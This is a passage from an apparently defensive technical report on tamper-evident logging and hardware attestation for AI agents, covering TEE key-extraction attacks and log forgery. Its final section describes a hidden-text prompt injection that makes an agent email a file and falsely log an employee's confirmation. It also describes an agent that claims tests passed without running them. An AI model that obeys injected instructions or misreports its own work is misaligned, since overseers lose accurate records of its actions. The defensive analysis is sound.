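and then erases Aᵢ. Schneier and Kelsey say plainly that no security measure can protect entries written after the attacker has taken control. If the break-in happens before the logger has erased the current key, the current entry is exposed too.

The scheme can't prevent deletion either. The trusted machine is supposed to detect it later, but Ma and Tsudik argue in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that it can't always do so. If an attacker breaks in after entry 100 and deletes the last five entries, the trusted machine can't tell that they existed unless it knows how many entries to expect. It usually doesn't, because most loggers write entries only when something happens.

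However, the attacker can't continue the log after truncating it, because writing a new entry 96 requires the erased key A₉₆. The log has to stop at entry 95. Schneier and Kelsey's logger ends each file with a closing entry, which the attacker can't forge at that point, so the trusted machine should flag any file that never closes. The truncation is likely to succeed only if someone reads the log while it is still open, which could easily happen with an agent that runs for weeks.

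Ma and Tsudik found a second weakness. An auditor who isn't fully trusted may check the hash chain and then send only the latest Y and Z to the trusted machine for confirmation. An attacker who broke in after entry 100 can change entry 60, recompute the chain, and use the current key to produce a valid latest Z. The trusted machine will confirm these values, so the auditor will wrongly accept the log. The trusted machine can detect the change only if it receives the whole log and checks every Zᵢ separately.

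Their remedy is to combine the separate codes into one running value and erase the earlier values. In simplified form,

Sᵢ = H(Sᵢ₋₁ ‖ HMAC(Aᵢ, *e*ᵢ)).

After the break-in, the attacker has S₁₀₀ but can't compute S₉₅ from it, so they can't produce a matching value for the shortened log. Ma and Tsudik also describe a version with public-key signatures, which an auditor can check without the trusted machine.

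All these schemes depend on the logger erasing its old keys. Erasure is plausible if the attacker is an outsider who arrives later. But a dishonest operator could take a snapshot of the virtual machine just after it starts, recover A₀ from the snapshot, and compute every later key. The operator could then rewrite the log from the first entry.

### Transparency logs

Schneier and Kelsey note that their scheme is unnecessary if the logger has a reliable connection to a trusted machine, since it could send each entry there immediately. Most agents have such a connection. It is harder to find someone whom the firm, the employee and the vendor all trust to store the entries.

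A *transparency log* reduces the need for this trust. Its operator stores hashes from many firms in a Merkle tree and regularly signs the root and the number of entries. Anyone can then ask for two kinds of proof.

An **inclusion proof** shows that a particular entry is in the tree. It works like the proofs for batches of records.

A **consistency proof** shows that a newer tree contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose an auditor saved the root of a tree with six entries, and the tree now has eight. Let L be the hash that covers entries 1 to 4, M the hash for entries 5 and 6, and N the hash for entries 7 and 8. The two roots are

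R₆ = H(L ‖ M)

R₈ = H(L ‖ H(M ‖ N)).

The log's operator sends L, M and N, and the auditor recomputes both roots without downloading the entries. If the operator had altered any of the first six entries, L or M would be different and the recomputed root would not match the saved R₆.

The log's operator can still fork the log by keeping two trees and showing each to different people. Every inclusion and consistency proof would be valid within its own tree. As with the copied virtual machine, the solution is for people to compare what they have seen.

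A *witness* is an independent organisation that remembers the last root it signed. It signs a new root only if a consistency proof shows that the new root extends the old one. Auditors accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

If there are *n* witnesses and an auditor requires *k* signatures, any two accepted roots share at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses. With five witnesses and four required signatures, the overlap is at least three, so a fork would require at least three witnesses to sign two conflicting histories. However, the log can't get new roots accepted if two witnesses are offline. Witnesses also add no protection if one company secretly controls most of them.

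Hardware counters and witnesses are two ways to deal with forks. With a trinket, two auditors who never communicate can rely on seeing the same entry 101, but they have to trust a chip that may be in the operator's building. Witnesses need no special hardware but have to exchange messages. Levin and colleagues compare TrInc with an older system, PeerReview, in which witnesses check every participant's messages and the extra traffic grows with the square of the number of witnesses. A transparency log's witnesses do much less work because they check only roots, perhaps once a minute. Witnesses seem the better choice for a dispute in which the operator is a suspect, though a firm could use both.

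### SCITT

The Internet Engineering Task Force has a standard architecture for this kind of log, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe it in RFC 9943, which came out in June 2026. It works roughly as follows:

1. An *issuer*, such as the firm that runs the document agent, signs a statement. This could be a log head or the hash of a batch of records.
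2. A *transparency service* checks the statement against its registration policy and adds it to an append-only log.
3. The service returns a *receipt*, a signed proof that the log includes the statement.
4. The issuer gives the statement and its receipt to an auditor, who can check both without contacting the service.

*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a companion standard also known as RFC 9942, defines the receipts. It was published the same month, as a Proposed Standard, which is the first level of the organisation's standards. A draft by Birkholz that defines how programs submit statements and collect receipts was waiting for final editing in mid-2026.

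SCITT was originally meant to track products such as software through a supply chain, but its procedure works the same way whatever a statement is about. The draft format for agent conversation records uses a type of signature that SCITT services accept and relies on SCITT to make the records hard to repudiate later. The draft also warns that agents' records may contain personal data, so a firm would do better to register a hash and keep the record itself private.

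A receipt shows that a statement is in a tree whose root the service signed. Auditors still need witnesses or some other way to compare roots, because the service could show other people a different tree.

### What registration establishes

Suppose the transparency service registered the record of email tx-23 at 10:04 on 6 March. If the service's clock is right, the record existed by then, but it might be much older. To set an earliest time as well, the logger can include the service's most recent root in the record. If the service signed that root at 10:03, the record in its current form must have been written between 10:03 and 10:04.

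Registration also gives everyone the same history, provided that witnesses prevent the service from forking its log. If the firm registers two versions of entry 101 and shows one to the employee's auditor and the other to the vendor's auditor, both are visible in the log. The service may accept both, since each has a valid signature, and an inclusion proof for one doesn't reveal the other. To find a second version, an auditor needs to search for every statement registered under the firm's name for that agent, or arrange for someone else to monitor them.

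The operator can still choose which record to register. It could run two copies of the agent at 10:00, compare the results at 10:20, register the more flattering record and delete the other. The log would look as if there had been only one run. The mail gateway could prevent this for emails by refusing to send a message until it receives a receipt for the matching record. The operator would then have to commit to one version before the email went out.

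Registration does not show that an entry is true. If the document agent records a confirmation that the employee never gave, the transparency log will preserve the false entry, along with good evidence of when it existed and who signed it.

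## What happens when the attestation hardware itself is broken?

In the attacks described so far, the hardware works as its makers intended. Host B's TPM signs only true statements about host B, and an intruder who borrows host A's TPM has to send it a request for every signature. But someone who copies the private attestation key out of the hardware can sign any statement on any computer.

### Worse than a relay

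A relay, as in the cuckoo attack, needs a genuine machine that has loaded the approved software and is online when the auditor's challenge arrives. A thief who has the key needs no such machine. If the auditor sends the nonce *n*, the thief picks an approved measurement *m*, invents a record and computes

σ = Sign_sk(*m* ‖ H(record) ‖ *n*),

exactly as genuine hardware would. The auditor receives *m*, the record and σ. Nothing in them depends on where the calculation took place, so no check of the signature can separate the forgery from real evidence. The nonce doesn't help either, because the thief signs it as soon as it arrives.

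The damage depends on which key the thief has and which machines the verifier accepts. Intel's processors use a chain of keys. Each processor has a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), and Intel issues a certificate for it that contains an identifier unique to the processor. The PCK certifies an attestation key, which signs the quotes:

Intel's root key → PCK → attestation key → quote

Someone who steals a PCK can create and certify new attestation keys. But Sakurai points out that the maker's certificate still ties the stolen PCK to the processor it came from. A verifier that accepts only host A's identifier will therefore reject quotes forged with a key from host B. If the verifier accepts any genuine processor, an attacker could use a PCK stolen from any one of them to fake evidence for every agent the verifier checks.

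### Earlier breaks of TPMs

Researchers broke TPMs in several ways before 2025, and the remedies differ.

*A Bad Dream* (Han et al., 2018) showed that someone with administrator rights could forge the PCR values of some machines by putting them to sleep. A TPM should restore its registers when the machine wakes. On the affected machines, a TPM with no saved state restarted with empty registers while the altered software was still in memory. That software could then extend the registers with the hashes of approved software, and the TPM would sign a false quote with a key that had never left the chip. The remedy was to install a firmware update from the machine's manufacturer or switch off that sleep mode. The paper also described a related flaw, since fixed, in tboot, a program that starts Linux with Intel's measured launch.

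*TPM-FAIL* (2020), by Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, recovered private keys from small differences in how long TPMs took to sign. On Intel's firmware TPM, an attacker already on the machine needed 4 to 20 minutes. Over a fast network, the researchers recovered a VPN server's key in about five hours. A separate, certified chip from STMicroelectronics also leaked its keys. Both companies fixed the flaw in new firmware.

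*faulTPM* (2023), by Jacob, Werling and colleagues, demonstrates an attack that exposes everything AMD's firmware TPM stores, including its keys, on Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. The attack requires two to three hours of physical access. The weakness is in the hardware, so an update can't remove it from processors already in use.

An auditor can partly account for these flaws. The firmware version in a quote helps show whether a TPM has the fix for TPM-FAIL, and the boot measurements can show whether the machine has the firmware fix for the sleep flaw. For faulTPM, the auditor has to know the processor model and who could have had physical possession of the machine for several hours.

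### Three breaks in 2025

The three attacks that matter most for confidential VMs came in autumn 2025. All three require someone to install an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory.

Keysight (2025) puts the cost of the first attack, WireTap, at about $1,000 and the second, Battering RAM, at under $50. Several of WireTap's researchers also developed the third, TEE.fail. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that they built their equipment from secondhand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

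| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Technology broken | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Access | Physical | Physical | Physical |
| Equipment | About $1,000 | Under $50 | Under $1,000 |
| Main result | An SGX attestation key and forged quotes | Access to protected memory | An Intel PCK and forged SGX and TDX quotes; on AMD, a signing key from inside a VM |
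| Makers' response | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |

The attacks are also quick. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by a developer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, reports that WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. WireTap's researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that keeps its data confidential, and received the secret value from which the network derives its keys.

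In The Hacker News (2025), researchers describe WireTap as mainly a breach of confidentiality and Battering RAM as mainly a breach of integrity. Either can make a log unreliable, because an attacker can steal a signing key by reading protected memory or alter what the logger writes by changing that memory.

TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for current servers. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation to extract the PCK from a machine with the status "UpToDate", which Intel's verification gives to machines with all current security updates. They then forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification with the same status. An auditor therefore can't rely on the update status to rule out this attack.

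Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that the products don't defend against physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise says that AMD's products don't defend against such attacks and that the company plans no mitigation.

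The makers had already excluded these attacks from what their TEEs protect against, but many people use TEEs for purposes that need that protection. Chuang and colleagues observe that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator. One of their examples is BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. They showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and profit from other people's transactions without detection. An auditor who suspects the firm behind the document agent is in much the same position as BuilderNet's users.

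### Stealing the log key instead

On AMD's newest processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted a key that ordinary encryption software was using inside a confidential VM, not AMD's own attestation key. Sakurai explains that Intel's SGX and TDX keep their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can reach them. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* treats the results for the two makers as similar despite this important difference.

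AMD's design limits the damage, but not enough to protect an agent's log. In the scheme for telling fifty copies of the document agent apart, copy 17's log key is in its VM's memory. An attacker who extracts the private half can sign any record as copy 17. The attestation report for the key is still genuine and its measurement still matches the reference value, so the attacker doesn't need to forge any attestation evidence.

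Keeping the log key in a separate TPM would stop an interposer on the memory from reading it, but would also bring back the problem of controlling who can ask the TPM for a signature. A verifier could require one signature from the TPM and another from inside the VM, so that a thief who had only the key from the VM's memory could not forge records.

### A borrowed GPU report

TEE.fail also undermines the attestation of graphics processors (GPUs). Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation report from a different computer as if it came from theirs. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news article from October 2025, explains that Nvidia's attestation reports don't identify the virtual machine that the GPU is working for. The article lists the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as the GPUs with this kind of protection.

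Normally, a verifier relies on evidence from the confidential VM to confirm its connection to the GPU. In Omega, for example, the main processor's report includes a hash of the GPU's report. An attacker who can forge the main processor's report can include the hash of any genuine GPU report, without breaking the GPU.

The researchers tried this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a chat interface for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

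In the dispute over tx-23, this attack could falsify the evidence about the model as well as the program. The firm could present a report from a protected GPU and a hash of the approved model's weights, even though a different model, running on an ordinary GPU, had requested the email.

### Are fixes coming?

The three breaks exploit the way current server processors encrypt memory. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated an update can't change this part of the hardware, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. An older version of SGX for consumer processors resisted these attacks, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version protects up to a terabyte. Sakurai, writing in 2026, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

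The Ritual developer describes a more ambitious, longer-term research effort, the Trustless TEE Initiative, which aims to build open chips whose keys come from physical unclonable functions. Probing such a chip would tend to destroy the key. The signing component alone should take four years to develop.

Some newer attacks need no physical access. In BadAML, published in 2025, a malicious host puts harmful code in the hardware-description tables it gives to a confidential VM. The VM's kernel runs the code, which can then read and change protected memory. Edgeless Systems, a confidential-computing company, reproduced the attack on AMD SEV-SNP.

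Intel TDX can measure these tables when a VM starts. But *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google Cloud publishes no signed reference values for them, so a customer has nothing to compare the measurement with. An auditor checking a confidential VM should ask whether the measurements cover the hardware tables and where the expected values come from. Updates can usually correct software flaws like this one, unlike the flaw behind the interposer attacks.

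### Where is the machine, and who owns it?

The hardware can't resist someone with an interposer, so the main response has been to find out whether anyone could have attached one. Ordinary attestation doesn't show this. Flashbots, a company that works on Ethereum infrastructure, notes that the evidence looks identical whether a server is in a large data centre or a garage.

Google, for example, publishes the firmware that Google Cloud's confidential VMs load. According to the Ritual developer, anyone can start that firmware on their own server and get a TDX quote that looks just like one from Google's data centre.

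After TEE.fail, many blockchain projects began to check where the hardware was located or to accept only processors on an allowlist. The Ritual developer found that every network that published a response either already restricted who could take part or added restrictions afterwards.

A verifier can get the missing evidence by checking either that the confidential VM is running on a server whose TPM a cloud provider has certified, or that the processor's identifier is on a list signed by someone trustworthy.

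### Data Center Execution Assurance

Rezabek and colleagues call their version of the first method Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It combines evidence from the processor's TEE with evidence from a TPM in the same server. In its stronger form, a customer rents a whole physical server and the verifier trusts none of the software beneath the confidential VM. It works roughly as follows:

1. **The server starts.** A processor feature called Intel TXT measures the hypervisor, the virtual TPM software and a small attestation program. The measurements go into PCRs 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
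2. **The provider vouches for the TPM.** The cloud provider has issued a certificate for the physical TPM's endorsement key. A TPM in somebody's garage would not have one.
3. **The physical TPM vouches for the virtual one.** The physical TPM signs a digest of the virtual TPM's attestation key, which works only with the approved values in PCRs 17 and 18.
4. **The confidential VM names its virtual TPM.** The VM puts the hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its TDX report.
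5. **The verifier compares the evidence.** It sends a nonce and receives a TDX report and a virtual TPM quote. It checks the signatures, the nonce in each, the certificates and the key hash. Then it compares the two sets of measurements.

The comparison is possible because the TEE and the virtual TPM both record how the VM started:

| What started | Virtual TPM | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | PCR 0 | Launch measurement |
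| Firmware settings | PCRs 1 and 7 | First extendable register |
| Operating system kernel | PCRs 2 to 5 | Second extendable register |
| Applications | PCRs 8 to 15 | Third extendable register |

PCR values can't be compared directly with TDX register values, because several PCRs correspond to one TDX register. A program has to replay the event log and calculate what each TDX register should contain. The program can run inside the VM and release only the result, which avoids revealing the VM's cloud region to every verifier.

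A weaker form of DCEA works for ordinary rented VMs. The provider runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, and the verifier trusts that the provider set up the keys correctly.

### Stopping mix-and-match evidence

DCEA is mainly designed to stop an attacker who runs the confidential VM on host B, in their own building, and forwards its TPM requests to a server in a data centre. The verifier then receives a genuine TDX report from host B and a genuine TPM quote from the data-centre server.

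If the two machines started different software, the measurements differ. If the attacker substitutes another virtual TPM's key, that key's hash doesn't match the one in the TDX report. If the attacker changes the data-centre server's hypervisor to answer outside requests, PCRs 17 and 18 change and the virtual TPM's key stops working. Old evidence fails because it has the wrong nonce. Rezabek and colleagues formally prove that the combined evidence must come from one machine, even if the attacker controls all the host's software.

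Matching measurements don't identify a machine, so Rezabek and colleagues rely on the TPM's certificate and the processor's identifier to identify it. It would be safer for the provider to record which TPM belongs with which processor.

The other limit is that the proof assumes nobody can forge a hardware signature, although stolen attestation keys are part of the paper's motivation. A thief with a stolen PCK could rent a VM in the data centre, get a genuine quote from its virtual TPM, and forge a TDX report with matching measurements and the right key hash. At least in the weaker form of DCEA, the quote and report together would seem to pass every check except a comparison with a list of the provider's processors. The paper discusses such lists, but as a separate method.

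The delays are short enough for checks made when an auditor's collector connects to the agent or when the logger signs a batch of records. The comparison takes about 0.2 seconds, which brings the total to about 0.6 seconds with a virtual TPM quote and a TDX attestation on Google Cloud. The total would be about 1.6 seconds with the slower TDX attestation on the local server. The quote and the attestation can run at the same time, and the verifier doesn't need a quote from the physical TPM for every check.

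Few firms could use the stronger form yet. Of the five cloud platforms that Rezabek and colleagues compared, only Google's fully supported both TDX and a hardware TPM on rented physical servers.

### TEE Anchor

Sakurai's TEE Anchor uses the second method and needs no TPM. To register host A, an administrator checks evidence containing the host's processor identifier against the manufacturer's certificates. The organisation then signs its own certificate containing that identifier. Later, the verifier checks host A's attestation as usual, checks the organisation's certificate, and confirms that both contain the same identifier.

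The organisation's certificates are public, so an attacker could copy host A's certificate and present it with a report from host B. The comparison would fail because the two hosts have different identifiers. It would fail even if the attacker had stolen host B's attestation key, because the maker's certificate for that key contains host B's identifier. TEE Anchor therefore covers the stolen-key case that DCEA's proof leaves out.

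In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took 5.2 milliseconds for TDX, which made verification 36% slower. For SGX it took 5.5 milliseconds but made verification only 4.5% slower, because that test included a slow connection to a remote verification service. Every other operation took less than 10 milliseconds. The prototype also handled AMD SEV-SNP and Arm's equivalent, although the Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware existed.

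TEE Anchor doesn't examine the host's software. A cloud provider could run a modified hypervisor on a properly certified machine, and the identifiers would still match. DCEA could detect the change, so a verifier with a lot at stake might use both.

### Who has to be trusted?

Three other schemes also link a machine to an organisation. The main difference between them is who signs the statement.

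**Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements** are closest to TEE Anchor. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft from July 2026, defines a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. The signer can be someone other than the owner, so a verifier has to decide whether it trusts the signer to know who owns the machine. Tools are at an early stage. The first version, announced by Benny_Intel in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, could extract a platform's identity but didn't yet produce signed endorsements.

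**AMD's provider keys**, called VLEKs, replace the key that a processor normally uses to sign its reports. AMD derives them from a secret it manages for each registered cloud provider. A valid signature therefore links the report to that provider, but the verifier must trust AMD to give the keys only to the right company. Sakurai notes that AMD appears to offer these keys only to cloud providers, which would exclude a firm with its own servers.

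**The Proof of Cloud registry** shares its name with the paper by Rezabek and colleagues but works differently. Several organisations jointly keep a list of processor identifiers and locations, and they add a new machine only by majority vote. At the basic level, people visit the machine and confirm who controls it. The Ritual developer writes that only this level is in operation and that visiting each processor doesn't scale. The plans include a level based on DCEA and another with continuous monitoring.

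| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| DCEA | The cloud provider, by certifying its TPMs | Intel TDX so far |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that signs its own certificates | Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Ownership endorsements | The owner or another signer | Intel |
| Provider keys | AMD and the cloud provider | AMD |
| Proof of Cloud registry | A majority of the member organisations | Any processor with a listed identifier |

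Every scheme also requires the verifier to trust the processor's maker. Sakurai writes that the maker knows either the attestation key or the secret from which the processor derives it, so the maker could in principle forge evidence.

The registry's structure best suits the dispute over tx-23 because no single company can add a machine, but the registry is currently the least practical option. TEE Anchor and Intel's endorsements are much easier to use, though their value depends entirely on who signs.

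### When the operator endorses itself

All these schemes assume that the endorsing organisation keeps attackers away from its machines. Sakurai's threat model excludes anyone with physical access to the organisation's servers. Rezabek and colleagues likewise assume that a cloud provider won't attack its own hardware, because the resulting scandal would harm the provider more than the attack could benefit it.

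The assumption is reasonable if the firm rents host A from a large cloud provider. The firm controls the software but can't enter the data centre. Google's sites have armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance. The provider also has little reason to help a customer fake a log. An attacker there would have to get equipment past the guards, attach it to a running server and retrieve the data. The Ritual developer thinks this would be hard to do without leaving traces or alerting colleagues.

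A government could pressure the provider more quietly. The same developer notes that in 2023 the US government issued over 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to mention the demand. Such pressure threatens confidential data more than the logs, but a provider forced to alter its firmware could affect the logs too.

If host A is in the firm's own server room, the firm is vouching for itself. Its employees could attach an interposer for 15 minutes, extract the key, and remove the equipment. The firm's certificate would still be valid and the identifier would still match, so the endorsement gives an outside auditor no protection against the operator, however strong the cryptography is.

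Ownership and physical control can also belong to different parties. A firm may own a server that sits in another company's building, and that company's staff may have a key to the rack. An ownership endorsement would correctly name the firm, but the auditor needs to know who can open the machine.

An independent authority could provide part of the missing evidence. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that such an authority could certify machines on a firm's premises if the machines had tamper-evident cases and kept records of intrusions. The authority would need to inspect host A before and after the dispute.

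Another option is to add a second operator. The Ritual developer points out that integrity improves when several operators do the same work, because one honest operator can expose a discrepancy in the results. An agent can't easily do everything twice, since it should send each email only once and a language model may answer differently the second time. But two loggers run by separate operators could receive the same events from the mail software, and a forger would then have to compromise each logger or persuade its operator.

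### Revoking a stolen key

When the processor's maker learns that a key has been stolen, it can *revoke* the key by adding its certificate to a signed list. Verifiers that check the latest list will then reject anything signed with the key.

TEE.fail demonstrated its attack with a bot that produced fake attestations using a genuine Intel key. Intel added the key to its revocation lists and asked verifiers to download versions issued after 2 pm Pacific time on 9 November, 12 days after the attack became public. Revocation protects only verifiers that update their lists, and a sample verification tool that came with the bot still accepted the fakes because it used an older copy.

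Intel could act because the researchers had announced the theft. If a thief uses a stolen key quietly, the maker has nothing to notice. Makers also don't always act quickly on problems they know about. According to a chronology by Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable SGX platforms kept their trusted status for months in 2022 after researchers disclosed the flaws.

With TEE Anchor, the organisation can revoke its own certificate for a machine without waiting for the hardware maker, and checking the organisation's revocation list adds less than a millisecond. This helps when an outsider has attacked the machine, but not when the operator stole the key, because the operator then has no reason to revoke the certificate.

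Intel's draft has no built-in way to withdraw an endorsement, so an outdated one remains valid until it expires. Intel's tool sets this period to five years by default. If a firm sold host A after one year, the buyer could use the old endorsement for another four unless verifiers learned of the sale some other way. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods.

The key may also have been stolen before the firm bought the machine. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's forum, Elod points out that someone could extract a key from a secondhand processor and wait months or years before using it. As a precaution, the firm can reset the processor's SGX identity at installation, which gives the platform a new identifier and makes endorsements of the old one useless. But a verifier that ignores endorsements will keep accepting the old key until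 Intel revokes it.

### Logs signed before the theft came to light

Revocation also affects genuine records signed by host A. Suppose Intel revokes host A's key in June, and the record of email tx-23 is signed with that key and dated 6 March. The date alone doesn't prove when the record was made, because anyone with the key can backdate a new one. Without other evidence, the auditor has to treat every record that depends on the key as doubtful. If the fifty copies of the document agent ran on host A, that could include all fifty of their logs.

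An outside registration date can rescue some of them. Let *r* be the time when a transparency log registered the record, and *s* the earliest time when someone could have stolen the key. If

*r* < *s*,

no thief could have made the record with the stolen key. Records from between *s* and the revocation are uncertain. They may be perfectly genuine, but the signature no longer shows it.

The auditor rarely knows when the theft happened, so they have to infer *s* from evidence about who had access to the machine. Suppose an independent inspector reset host A's identity, sealed its case in January, and found the seal intact on 20 April. The earliest possible theft by interposer is then 20 April, so a record that the transparency log registered on 6 March still counts as evidence. If the firm had unsupervised access to host A from the start, *s* is the day the firm received it, and registration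 can't rule out forgery by the firm for any of the records.

Registration still limits what a dishonest firm can do, because a key stolen in May can't add a record to March's part of the transparency log. The auditor should also keep the certificates and revocation list it used for each check. Otherwise, it may be unable to show later that the key was valid at the time.

A dishonest operator could also exploit revocation. If the genuine log shows that the document agent sent tx-23 without permission, the firm could publish host A's key and claim that a thief wrote the damaging entry. Signatures alone couldn't refute that claim. But if the firm had registered the entry on 6 March, using an account that doesn't depend on host A's key, it would have to explain why it submitted a thief's record as its own.

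## Can a correctly attested machine write a false log?

Host A's log can be wrong even if its hardware is sound, the inventory lists the right key for it, and it has loaded only approved software. Another machine may send it false information, hidden instructions may redirect the agent, or the agent may describe its own actions inaccurately. Some actions may never reach the log, and an attacker may change the logging program in memory after host A has measured it.

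Host A's load-time measurements match in all these cases. To judge an entry, the auditor has to know where the logging program got the information in it.

### A payment that nobody made

Suppose the document agent can also pay invoices, using a payment tool on host B, which an attacker has taken over. When the agent requests a payment, host B replies that the payment went through but sends no money. Host A's logger accurately records every message, including the false reply.

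| Entry | What host A recorded | What the attestation supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Request from the employee's account: "Pay invoice 88" | Host A received this message in the employee's session | Whether the employee wrote it |
| 42 | The model's response, with a call to the payment tool | The agent's program received this response | Whether the approved model produced it, if the model runs elsewhere |
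| 43 | Request to host B to pay €4,800 | Host A sent this request | Whether host B acted on it |
| 44 | Reply from host B: "Paid, reference 7Q2" | Host A received this reply | Whether anyone paid |
| 45 | Message to the employee: "I have paid invoice 88" | The agent sent this message | Whether the message is true |

The third column assumes that an auditor has examined the logger's code and that the log is tied to host A's attestation evidence. Even then, the attestation supports only claims about messages that host A sent or received.

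Entry 45 is the most misleading because in it the agent states host B's claim as fact. Someone who reads only that entry may take it as evidence from an attested machine. The logger can reduce this risk by linking entry 45 to entry 44, its only source.

Attesting host B as well would help if the attacker had replaced the payment software, but not if the attacker had changed the running program in memory or the genuine program had received a false answer from somewhere else. Each machine added to the chain has its own inputs, so the auditor eventually needs a record from whoever moves the money, in this case the bank.

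Host B could also sign its replies. The signature on entry 44 would show that someone with host B's key made the false claim and that host A's operator didn't invent it. That may be enough if the dispute is about whether the agent on host A recorded events honestly.

A logger could hash each tool reply when it arrives and again when it goes to the model, as Bicakci's grant-evaluation system does with applications. By comparing the hashes, the auditor could tell whether host B sent the false text or host A's software introduced it. In Bicakci's design, software outside the TEE computes the first hash, so that software needs protection too.

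### Hidden instructions

A document could contain white text on a white background that tells the agent to email the file to a press address and record that the employee confirmed. This is a *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. If the agent obeys, its log is false, but its measurements still match. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a cryptographic proof could even correctly show that a hijacked agent had permission to read the data it then stole.

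*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats prompt injection as outside the scope of attesting infrastructure. The framework is a draft from MITRE, an American research organisation, and two companies. It includes a signed list of approved data sources and flags connections to any others. This would catch a connection to an unknown server, but not a malicious document from an approved one.

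The injected text in this example has two effects, and only one makes the log false. If the agent sends email tx-23 and the logger records it, that entry is true, and the auditor can correctly attribute the email to copy 17. The saved context may also contain the hidden text, which would explain why the agent sent the email. The false entry is the record of the employee's confirmation. The injected text can produce that entry if the model writes it, but not if the chat interface writes it when someone clicks a button.

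Bicakci's design removes invisible text and control characters before the model sees a document, and searches for suspicious phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. It records what it finds, so an auditor can see that someone attempted an attack. Bicakci accepts that new ways of hiding instructions may get past these rules.

### When an agent describes its own work

An agent can misreport its actions even without an attacker. When a coding agent ends a task with "I ran the tests and they all passed", that sentence comes from a language model rather than the test program, and the agent may not have run the tests. If the log stores that sentence as a test result, the hardware will protect a false record.

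The log should therefore keep the model's statements separate from the events recorded by the software that carried out its actions. The draft format for agent conversation records already has separate entry types for the two. An auditor can look for a tool call that started the tests and a result showing that they passed. If the log contains neither, the auditor should give the agent's summary very little weight.

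Sokolov compares an agent's signed record to an aircraft crew's logbook, and hardware attestation to a flight recorder that the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. The comparison explains why independent custody matters, but it overstates what attestation records. A flight recorder takes readings from the aircraft's instruments during the flight, whereas a quote mostly describes the software that host A loaded. That software still produces the record of what the agent did. The equivalent of a flight recorder would be a logger that the agent's actions have to pass through.

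### Moving the logger into a gateway

A *gateway* is a program that forwards the agent's requests to the mail server, the payment tool and other services, much as the platform in Omega does. Unlike that platform, a gateway can run in a confidential VM separate from the agent, with its own measurement and signing key.

For email tx-23, the gateway would copy the recipient's address from the request, write the entry and then forward the email. The agent could still give the employee the wrong address in its summary, but it couldn't change the gateway's entry. It also couldn't leave the email out of the log if it had no other way to send one.

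One way to ensure this is to block other network routes. Another is to keep passwords and API keys away from the agent. Otsuka and colleagues describe a *token vault*, which stores the real credentials and gives the agent only a reference to them. If the vault is part of the gateway, the agent can't log in to the mail server directly, even if it finds an open network connection.

A gateway can also bring scattered records together. In the Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to connect to tools, each tool may keep its own log. Otsuka and colleagues note that nothing in a tool call refers back to the consent or policy decision that authorised it. The gateway could number every request and store it with the permission that allowed it.

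Several things can still bypass the gateway's log:

- The agent can change files inside its own VM without sending anything through the gateway.
- A tool can do more than the agent requested. If the mail server forwards a second copy of tx-23, the gateway sees only the first.
- The agent can hide data in traffic that the gateway allows, for example in the names it looks up on the internet or in the timing of its messages.
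- Employees can run agents that were never connected to the gateway. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents, but monitored or secured only 47.1% of them on average. Strict rules may make this worse by pushing employees towards unapproved tools.

To read the agent's messages, the gateway has to decrypt each connection and open a new one to the other side. Spina and colleagues explain that this breaks attested TLS, because the client's connection ends at the gateway instead of at the attested agent. An extra layer of encryption between the client and the agent would restore the link but stop the gateway from reading the messages. For logging, it seems better to attest the gateway too and tie the evidence to the connection between it and the agent. The auditor then has to trust the gateway to forward messages unchanged.

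A gateway wouldn't have prevented the false payment record. It would have received host B's reply, recorded it accurately and passed it on.

### Comparing both sides' records

An auditor can check host A's log against the logs of the machines it communicated with. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) built PeerReview, a general system for doing this. Every machine keeps a tamper-evident record of the messages it sends and receives, and other machines, called witnesses, inspect that record.

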